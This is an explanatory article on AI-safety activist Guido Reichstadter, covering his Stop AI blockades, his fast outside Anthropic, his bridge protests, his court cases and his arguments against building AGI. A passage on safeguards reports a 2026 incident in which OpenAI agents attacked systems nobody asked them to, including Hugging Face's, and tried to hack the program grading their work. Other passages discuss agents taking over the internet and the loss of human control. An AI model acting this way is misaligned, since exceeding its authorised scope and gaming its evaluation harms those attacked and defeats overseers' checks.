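# Guido Reichstadter's interviews and public statements on stopping AI, and how the press portrayed them

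## Who Guido Reichstadter is and when the interviews took place

Guido Reichstadter is an American activist from Florida who wants governments to end the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence and breaks the law nonviolently in support of that goal. In 2024 he co-founded Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area. He helped block the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2024 and 2025, and in September 2025 he fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, a rival. In May 2026 he spent five days on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest both the war on Iran and AI. Reporters mostly interviewed him during these protests or in the weeks and months after them.

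Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in every important respect. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Activists do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In a press release, Stop AI (2025) equates AGI with "smarter-than-human AI", which is closer to superintelligence, and then quotes OpenAI's more modest definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference matters little for the group's purposes because it wants a permanent ban on both.

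### Before the AI protests

Reichstadter gave the fullest account of his early life in an interview on the news program Democracy Now! on May 11, 2026. He said he joined the Marines straight out of high school, partly because of his conservative evangelical upbringing. At university he learned about the history of American intervention abroad, and in 2003, in the run-up to the invasion of Iraq, he refused to train or deploy. He recalls telling the Marines that they could let him go or send him to jail, "but you can't force me to do what's wrong." The program describes him as a former Marine reservist who left the service after that refusal.

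He later worked as a jeweler, according to Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026), and Fox News' *DC bridge protester reveals reason behind his 24-hour occupation* reports that he had studied math and physics.

Reichstadter's two protests in 2022 were unrelated to AI. In April he went without food for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change, according to Morgan's (2026) profile in the online magazine UnHerd. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights across the country, on June 24, he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington with a flag and a large green banner. My9NJ's *Demonstrator who scaled Frederick Douglass Bridge* reports that he told the local station FOX 5 from the top that he was happy to stay there day after day, although his water bottle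 had rolled away when he opened his pack. He also spoke to Business Insider, and Dawson's article there, *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*, gives his age as 42.

Reichstadter slept on the bridge and was taken into police custody when he came down the next afternoon, according to NBC Washington's *Pro-Abortion-Rights Protester Slept on Frederick Douglass Bridge*. The climb lasted 28 hours. He pleaded guilty to misdemeanor unlawful entry, Koch (2026) reported for Fox News. He received a suspended 90-day sentence, a $50 fine and 18 months' probation, according to court records cited by The Washington Times (2026).

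### From Pause AI to Stop AI

Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that AI had worried him for about 25 years, since he first heard that someone might build an AGI. At the time, people thought it could be hundreds of years off. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the fear concrete, and he became involved with Pause AI, a campaign group founded by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma in May 2023. The group wants companies to halt AI development until they can do it safely, and it forbids its members to break the law.

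Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student from Seattle, through Pause AI. Kirchner had been organizing protests under the name "No AGI". On February 12, 2024, he held one outside OpenAI with PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to go further than legal protests like that one.

Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," referring to the two men, in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), an article for Fortune. PauseAI US had given a milder account in a November 2025 statement, which a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, posted with the text of WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The organization said that Stop AI was formed because Pause AI's leadership would not let the two men carry out illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Morgan,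 who had talked to Reichstadter, wrote that the pair bonded over forms of civil resistance that Pause AI did not allow. All three accounts attribute the split to disagreement over such tactics, but it is unclear how much the men chose to leave and how much Elmore forced them out.

Stop AI uses nonviolent direct action, which is protest that physically interferes with what it opposes, often illegally, without harming anyone. The group has never been large. KQED (2025), the San Francisco public broadcaster, described it as mostly a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, where Reichstadter had moved from Miami. Press accounts usually name him and Kirchner as the founders, but the group's release of July 24, 2025 lists a third, Derek Allen.

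That release still listed Reichstadter as a press contact. Morgan writes that he left a month later, in August 2025, amid internal disputes, but Stop AI said in an April 2026 X post, quoted by Goldman, that it had removed both him and Kirchner during 2025. (Kirchner's departure came in November, after he allegedly assaulted another member; he then disappeared.) Reichstadter still had ties to the group in 2026, when he spoke at a Stop AI press conference in San Francisco and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) called him the best-known activist "currently affiliated" with it. But the fast, the December 2025 arrest and the second bridge climb all came after August 2025, so his statements during them are best read as his own views, not Stop AI's position, even where an interviewer introduced him as the group's founder.

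### The protests and the interviews

Between October 2024 and February 2025, protesters held blockades at OpenAI's offices, obstructing the entrances or chaining them shut. The best documented blockade was on Saturday, February 22, 2025, when the offices were closed. Reichstadter gave a short speech, locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and sat in front of the door with others until the police came. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* confirms that Reichstadter was one of those arrested.

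Reichstadter began his fast outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, with a folding chair and a chalkboard that listed September 1, 2025 as day one. He took only vitamins and electrolytes, and asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the story, by Morgan's account, while the two companies did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he later said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

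On December 3, 2025, he announced on X that he would go back to OpenAI, although a judge had barred him from the premises. Police arrested him there the next day. He was still in the county jail without bond on December 5, the day his trial for the earlier blockades had been due to start.

Reichstadter's second bridge climb came during a trip to Washington to hear Senator Bernie Sanders host a discussion on the dangers of AI. Two days after arriving, on Friday, May 1, 2026, he went up the same 168-foot arch as in 2022, this time with a black banner and a small tent. He climbed the last part barefoot for grip. Photographs and messages went out on X throughout, and on Tuesday he posted that he would come down and expected to be arrested, as Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge ending 5-day stand* (2026) reported. His water had run out on Sunday, according to Washington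 Examiner's *Frederick Douglass bridge protester climbs down after five days in the sky*. He had hoped to stay up long enough for an interview with Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, but the wind ruined the sound. Shortly before 9:30 on Wednesday morning he packed up, walked part of the way down and stepped into the basket of a fire truck, as WTOP's *Man comes down from DC's Frederick Douglass Bridge Wednesday ending 6-day protest* (2026) describes from video. Reports give the length of the protest as five or six days, depending on whether they count the morning of the descent.

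The table sets the protests against AI beside the main interviews and statements that came out of each.

| Date | Protest | Outlet or channel | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to February 22, 2025 | Blockades of OpenAI | KQED | Speech at the doors on the last date, quoted in a news report that December |
| September 2025 | 30-day fast outside Anthropic | X; Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge | Own posts; news coverage |
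| November 2025 | Court hearing over the blockades | KQED | Press conference |
| December 3 and 4, 2025 | Return to OpenAI and arrest | X; KQED | Post announcing the protest; news report |
| February 23, 2026 (published) | None: a hike in the Berkeley Hills, some months after the fast | UnHerd (Morgan) | Profile based on an interview |
| May 1 to 6, 2026 | Occupation of the Frederick Douglass bridge | X; Fox News | Posts and photographs; interview during the occupation |
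| May 11, 2026 | After the bridge | Democracy Now! | Broadcast interview with transcript |
| May 14, 2026 | After the bridge | Washingtonian | Magazine interview |

These sources vary in how good they are as evidence of what Reichstadter thinks. The Democracy Now! transcript includes the questions and his full answers, but the interview is short and split between Iran and AI. Morgan and the Washingtonian writer had more material, or at least a less hurried setting, but they print only selected quotations. The posts on X are entirely in his own words, but there was no interviewer to ask follow-up questions.

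### The court cases

Reichstadter has faced charges in two cities. In San Francisco, prosecutors charged him, Kirchner and a third Stop AI member, Wynd Kaufmyn, with trespassing and other misdemeanors over the OpenAI protests. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. None of the three denied blocking the doors. KQED reported that they wanted a trial because it would publicize their cause. In November 2025, their defense team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a theater. A court quashed the subpoena in December.

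The trial date moved from December 5 to January 29, and Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. On the day the trial opened, she said that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue the necessity defense, the claim that breaking a law was justified by the need to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. On June 9, 2026, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had found her guilty on all four counts (*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, 2026). The counts were interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

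The case centered on the blockade of February 22, 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, OpenAI called 911, and officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but the protesters stayed where they were.

Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds, Mishaan told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, 2026). On the other three counts, Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail and would serve about seven, starting on August 14. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service instead, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes her as the first person to go to jail for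 such a protest. Reichstadter had been in a San Francisco cell the previous December, so this can only be true of a jail sentence after conviction.

Kaufmyn's conviction is a bad sign for Reichstadter, who chained the same door on the same afternoon. His position is probably worse than hers, because he is also accused of defying the order to stay away from OpenAI. He missed a San Francisco court date on May 5, 2026, while he was on top of the bridge. He told Washingtonian that the court had issued warrants and that he planned to deal with them that week.

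In Washington, police charged him with three offenses when he came down: crowding, obstructing or incommoding; unlawful entry; and failure to obey an officer. By May 11 he was describing only two, a federal charge of unlawful entry and a local one of failure to obey. He had also pleaded guilty to unlawful entry after the 2022 climb. He was under an order to stay 100 yards away from the bridge.

The last reported status of Reichstadter's own cases is from May 14, 2026, when the San Francisco charges and warrants were open and a hearing in Washington was due on June 11. No plea, verdict or dismissal in either city has been reported since.

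## What Reichstadter says is wrong with building AGI

Reichstadter has made much the same case against AGI in all his main interviews about it. He argues that frontier companies (those building the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are trying to make systems that surpass people, and that none has a practical plan for controlling them. He says the companies' own leaders admit the danger. In his view, no company has the right to impose that danger on everyone else without consent, so the work has to stop.

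At the start of his fast in September 2025, Reichstadter left a handwritten letter for Dario Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby. The date was September 1 according to SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, and September 2 according to Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*. In the letter, he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to end the global race. If Amodei refused, he was to meet Reichstadter and explain why he felt he had "the right to put our society in danger".

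He put the same points to the Standard as three demands: that the company stop, use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and explain. He probably always meant the explanation as a fallback. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he said in a Futurism interview, Wilkins' *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

### Are such systems coming?

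Reichstadter told Wilkins that systems that "exceed human capabilities in every important respect" would be "an entirely new class of danger". SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* reports his concern that the breakthrough that produces such a system could be a "point of no return". Rogue actors could then use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, or AI could gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and use up resources that humans need to survive. He expects safeguards against misuse to fail. He told Zhou that if a company releases a model that can design a bioweapon and tries to block users from that ability, some bad actor will find a way to exploit it. He told Morgan that AI systems could become powerful enough "even without consciousness, to control the world".

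In 2025 many people would have objected that nobody was close to building AGI. Wilkins wrote in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* that policy and technology scholars thought AGI was likely decades away, if it ever came. They believed companies talked up a "race to AGI" to keep investors, scare regulators and win defense contracts.

Reichstadter replied that no one can predict the date, and that the decisive idea might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers right now". This is a weak argument for urgency because it applies to almost any invention. Stop AI made a worse argument in its July 2025 press release, calling OpenAI's o3 model "potentially AGI" based on a single test, although o3 was far from the "smarter-than-human AI" that the release warned about.

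Stronger support for his case came in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The estimate makes sense only if he thinks very powerful systems could well arrive by then. Both men work for a company that benefits when people believe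 in its technology, and neither gave a date for AGI. Even so, "decades away" is much harder to defend now than when Wilkins reported it.

### Could anyone control them?

Reichstadter told Wilkins that none of the companies has "any practical roadmap for how to control that power once they build it". The rest of his argument would be much weaker if the companies did know how to control a superintelligence.

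Amodei has answered it at length, though not to Reichstadter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, they can make the risks "very small". In the September essay, he argued that today's models are finally good enough to learn from. He compared studying alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) in 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

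This is a sensible research program, but it is not a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Hubinger has said so. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was right about the danger. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Reichstadter had said nearly the same thing outside Anthropic's office a year earlier.

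The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good work will keep later systems safe too. Even today's safeguards have failed badly at least once. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

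### What the companies' leaders admit

"This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," Reichstadter told the Standard. His evidence is Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Amodei gave a figure at the top of that range on September 17, 2025, the seventeenth day of the fast, when he told an audience in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

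In November 2026, he said that developers can make the risks very small. This may not be a change of mind, because the 25% could be a forecast of what will happen, while "very small" could describe what careful developers could achieve.

Other well-known estimates vary enormously, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) show.

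| Person | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (September 2025) | AI going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% (September 2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade | Stanciuc |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
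| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure | "Doom", which he thinks "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

LeCun says any such number is a wild guess, and he has a point, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Reichstadter also somewhat overstates what Amodei's figure means, because things could go very badly without killing Reichstadter or his children.

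But his argument can hold even if the numbers are far too high. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. If Amodei's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would be 2.5%, or one in 40, and few people would board a plane with that risk either.

### Consent, and the reply that AGI is coming anyway

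Reichstadter told Wilkins that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" because they are "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". He had made the point more aggressively at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes him as saying that what goes on there "is not a legitimate business" and that people have a right to protect their own lives from it. Coxon made the point more calmly when he resigned, saying that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

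Anthropic argues publicly that someone will build AGI whatever Anthropic does, so careful developers ought to be in the lead. Amodei described the passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November he called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

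Reichstadter told The Verge during the fast that the claim of inevitability was "a myth" and "self-serving". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company does benefit from the argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

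Calling AGI "inevitable" could mean that nobody can prevent it, or only that one company cannot prevent it by quitting. The first claim is too strong. Anthropic itself now asks governments to help control the pace of AI, which would be pointless if nobody could control it.

The second is much more plausible. RogerDearnaley spelled it out in a comment under StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology and only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%, and the people Reichstadter wants to protect are worse off. The numbers are only illustrative, but this argument is the best reply to the demand that Anthropic stop on its own.

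This calculation depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals and on its presence not speeding everyone up. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this effect is serious, because Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too. The calculation also doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because Anthropic would still be risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to it.

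A ban would also harm people without their consent. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people would die because of a halt they never agreed to. Reichstadter calls the benefits "speculative", but the catastrophe is speculative too, so he needs a reason to give it more weight. The best one available to him is that extinction is irreversible, while a delayed cure can still come later, though too late for some.

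### The demand to stop and the training delay

In 2026, Anthropic moved some way toward the second demand, for international negotiations. It floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down". By Fudan University's account, the proposal also required frontier laboratories in several countries to stop together under verification, because Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world safer.

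The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort on the pace of AI. The statement, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asks for help developing the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

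On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

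Reichstadter wanted the work to end, but Anthropic only postponed one stage of work on one model. Amodei had already written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether even the six-week delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and have plenty to do on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called some earlier slowdowns a good first step in Fortune (2026), but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the frontier companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

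The delay weakens the excuse that a company can't slow down unless its rivals do. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted that delay without waiting for its rivals. A company that can delay this long can presumably delay somewhat longer, though it doesn't follow that it could stop permanently and achieve anything by doing so.

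Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind, made a demand that is harder to refuse on these grounds. He asked DeepMind to halt if other companies did the same, which is close to Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a joint pause. Reichstadter's third demand was for an explanation in person. Anthropic did not answer the fast, so Amodei's essays are the closest thing to that explanation.

### Permanent ban or conditional pause

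In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview recorded during his fast, Reichstadter said Stop AI's founding principle is that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built". He contrasted this with the conditional halt that Pause AI calls for.

Stop AI argued in the July 2025 press release that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. Because extinction is irrecoverable, the group said, the burden of proving "absolute safety" falls on the developers. It concluded that nobody should ever build such a system, since developers cannot meet that burden.

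The argument requires only that nobody could know in advance that control would last, not that control is impossible. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems help only if the stronger one behaves the same way, and a system much cleverer than its testers might behave well only until the tests ended.

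This standard is impossible to meet, because no experiment can show that anything will stay safe forever, including technologies that nearly everyone accepts. Stop AI therefore has to argue that when the worst outcome is extinction, even a very small remaining risk is too much. People who expect large benefits from AI, or who think it might reduce other serious dangers to humanity, can reasonably disagree.

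A conditional pause assumes that researchers might one day solve the control problem and that the rest of us could tell if they had. Otherwise the pause would either never end or end by mistake. Amodei shares the first assumption, with more confidence, because he thinks developers can work out how to build AI safely while they keep building it. Stop AI and Pause AI would both halt frontier development today. Their demands would differ only if someone produced a convincing safety method, and Hubinger's admission suggests that won't happen soon.

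Reichstadter's practical proposal in September 2025 would suit either group for now. He told Zhou that he wanted the world's superpowers to agree to prohibit the development of advanced AI. He admitted that nobody knew how long an agreement would take, and he thought the bad consequences would be inevitable if the systems were built first.

### War, surveillance and authoritarian rule

Reichstadter has also named harms that do not depend on superintelligence, including in interviews with The Verge in 2025 and Democracy Now! in 2026. The statement that opened his fast said that companies and others were using AI "to inflict serious harm on our society today". He was more specific in May 2026, when he told Democracy Now! that AI was being developed as a weapon of war and as "a tool for the advancing fascist movement to surveil and control the society". He said that such control makes war possible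 and resistance more difficult, and that if nobody stops the growth of AI, "it will destroy democracy, and it will probably destroy the world".

The claim about military targeting came from the interviewer, Amy Goodman. She read out Michael Klare's statement that AI had "played a major role in selecting targets" in the American air and missile campaign against Iran, and asked whether Reichstadter connected the two issues. With about 30 seconds left, he agreed and moved on to surveillance, so the interview provides no independent evidence for the claim.

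Stop AI broadened its message around the same time. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group was talking more about autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and job losses alongside existential risk.

These harms don't fit well with Reichstadter's argument about control, because a government that uses AI to pick targets or watch its citizens needs a system that obeys, and his main fear is of systems that don't. A ban on AGI would also leave existing military and surveillance tools in place. But these harms still support his case by giving people who doubt the extinction risk a reason to oppose more powerful AI. Amodei has the same fear but cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason to keep developing it.

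Reichstadter's core argument was the same during the fast and on the bridge. In both years he warned of a point of no return, cited what experts and developers themselves say about the danger, and wanted an international agreement to stop it. War and authoritarian rule became much more prominent in his statements in 2026. His first post from the bridge listed three aims: ending the war, removing the Trump administration from power, and warning about AI.

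## Why Reichstadter chose blockades, a fast and a bridge

Reichstadter justified the blockade of February 22, 2025 as a form of self-defense. According to KQED, he said before chaining OpenAI's front doors that people facing an imminent threat to their lives have a "right of necessity" to use nonviolent direct action against it. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would put their bodies on the line to keep the company from building AGI, and invited anyone who agreed to join.

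The offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade delayed little work, if any. Even on a weekday, chaining a door would mostly just inconvenience a company whose engineers can work from home and whose models run in data centers elsewhere.

Before its first sit-in at OpenAI, planned for a Monday in October 2024, Stop AI claimed that a few people could easily stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centers. One of its organizers immediately qualified this, saying that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping AI would take many larger communities. The organizer's version is much more plausible, and chaining up a closed office makes sense only under that version.

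### The necessity defense

Necessity is also a defense in court. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm, that they had no adequate legal alternative, and that they did not create a greater danger than the one they wanted to avoid. They must also show that they believed breaking the law was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed the same. Climate activists have tried this defense with mixed results.

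The protesters' sincerity is easy to accept. At a press conference before a hearing in November 2025, Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". She asked people to imagine what they would do if they believed that, and many would probably do something drastic.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The police had offered the protesters the public sidewalk, which was a legal though less dramatic alternative. One to three years also leaves time for lobbying, lawsuits and elections. Reichstadter said at the same press conference that the companies were pushing everyone toward the edge of a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is". That uncertainty is a sensible reason to act early, but it makes an emergency harder to prove in court.

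Kaufmyn's jury was the first to consider whether fear of the technology justified breaking the law. The jurors were not persuaded that hers did, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report. The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". She probably overstates the danger. A chained exit could trap people in a fire, but Jenkins's account of the blockade does not mention anyone inside.

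### The trial as publicity

Stop AI wanted a trial from the beginning. In October 2024 it planned to block OpenAI's gate repeatedly until a court kept the protesters in custody, and then to plead necessity. The group hoped that an acquittal would leave it free to go on blocking doors. That was too optimistic, because one jury's acquittal does not bind the next.

The plan worked better as a way of getting attention. Stop AI said the trial would be "the first time in human history" that a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. Sam Altman was served a subpoena while on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and it made national news months before any jury sat, although he never had to testify.

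Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason for the subpoena, which he saw as a demand that Altman admit to "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". He was right that they led to the subpoena, since it depended on the criminal case that resulted from the arrests. The blockades barely affected OpenAI's work, but reporters could follow the court case for more than a year.

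Kaufmyn's punishment brought more coverage. Before starting her jail term in August 2026, she said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm", according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). So the plan did not depend on an acquittal, although one would have been a bigger story and would have given the group a jury's agreement that its fear was reasonable.

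### Courage and the Birmingham children's march

Reichstadter thinks the public already has enough arguments. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he said he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many of them immediately agreed that AI would "end up killing us all". The interviewer titled part of the video "Courage, not rational argument". Reichstadter made the same point the following May, when he told Washingtonian that people had the power to end both the war and the danger from AI, and that "the question is whether we have the courage."

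People who stop to talk to a protester are not a fair sample, and some may only be polite. Better evidence that the worry is common comes from a 2023 poll that Stop AI cited, in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, as one of the group's organizers admitted, and someone who gives that answer may not believe it strongly enough to give up an afternoon, let alone go to jail. Such people might need better arguments as well as more courage.

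Reichstadter was less patient with those who clearly do believe it. The interview turned to why Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, was not fasting too. "That's a good question," Reichstadter said. "People can find many different reasons not to do things." With that remark, he treated the reasons as excuses. But Yudkowsky could share all of his fears and still think that a fast would not help, as plenty of people with the same fears did.

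Reichstadter cited the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, as evidence that sacrifice works. He said that 5,000 schoolchildren went to jail in the children's march, and that this changed how the entire country saw the issue and "led directly to the introduction of the civil rights act".

His account is broadly correct. From May 2, 1963, thousands of young people left school to march, and the police filled the jails with them. President Kennedy called for a civil rights law on national television on June 11, and Congress passed one the next year. The figure of 5,000 arrests is probably too high, since other accounts more often put the number at two or three thousand.

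The arrests in Birmingham did not change public opinion on their own. The police turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, and people around the world saw the photographs. The organizers were also running a boycott of downtown stores, which gave local businesses a reason to settle. Reichstadter had neither advantage when he fasted outside Anthropic. The company left him there, and one man's fast does not drive away its customers. Birmingham is therefore weak evidence for a fast by one person, though it is good evidence for mass protest against an opponent that overreacts in public.

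### Objections to the fast

Some of the sharpest criticism of the fast came from people who also fear superintelligence. They argued about it in online forums throughout September 2025, and several called it brave but pointless. One critic had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and was not convinced that he had a reasonable idea of how it would change things. He seemed to the critic to be fasting because it felt like the right thing to do.

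The critics' main complaint was that he had no leverage. A hunger strike puts pressure on a target that might realistically give in or would look like a villain for refusing. They did not expect Anthropic to abandon its business over one outsider's fast, or the public to think worse of the company for carrying on. They also argued that the company could wait out a protester who was not prepared to die, while one who was would throw away a life that could do far more for the cause.

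A few hours before he started his own fast in London, Trazzi had explained why Anthropic might be a good choice. He wrote that many of its employees care about safety, so a man fasting at the entrance would cause more debate inside the company than at other companies. He also thought that Amodei, who had spoken openly about the risks, would look inconsistent if he acted against such a protest, and that Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting. No meeting followed, but the point about employees is a good one, because a company depends much more on its researchers than on the goodwill of passers-by, and some of Anthropic's researchers were already worried.

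Trazzi also defended his own protest on the grounds that its demand was modest. It asked DeepMind to promise to halt if all the other major companies did. Even a skeptic of the fasts called this a smart move, because DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing. The critic who had talked to Reichstadter replied that the promise would change nothing, because the other companies would never all stop unless the government made them. He thought it would be better to ask DeepMind to lobby for a halt that covered everyone. The statement that Amodei and other employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026 was a partial step toward such lobbying.

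Others doubted that the fast would bring useful attention. They argued that it shows someone is terrified without explaining why he is right, and that people who find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd may dismiss him as a crank. One forum user expected the news to reach only people who already agreed. Supporters usually replied that fasting is a stronger signal than saying AI might kill everyone, because few people will go hungry for that belief, and a stranger who sees someone do so may wonder what he knows. They also hoped to make the risk of extinction a normal subject of public debate.

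Both sides were mostly guessing. One participant who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests was about 90% confident that they work, and thought people in these circles were too quick to dismiss protest, but was very unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes. A fast shows how strongly one person feels, but it doesn't show politicians how many votes could be at stake, as a march of thousands does.

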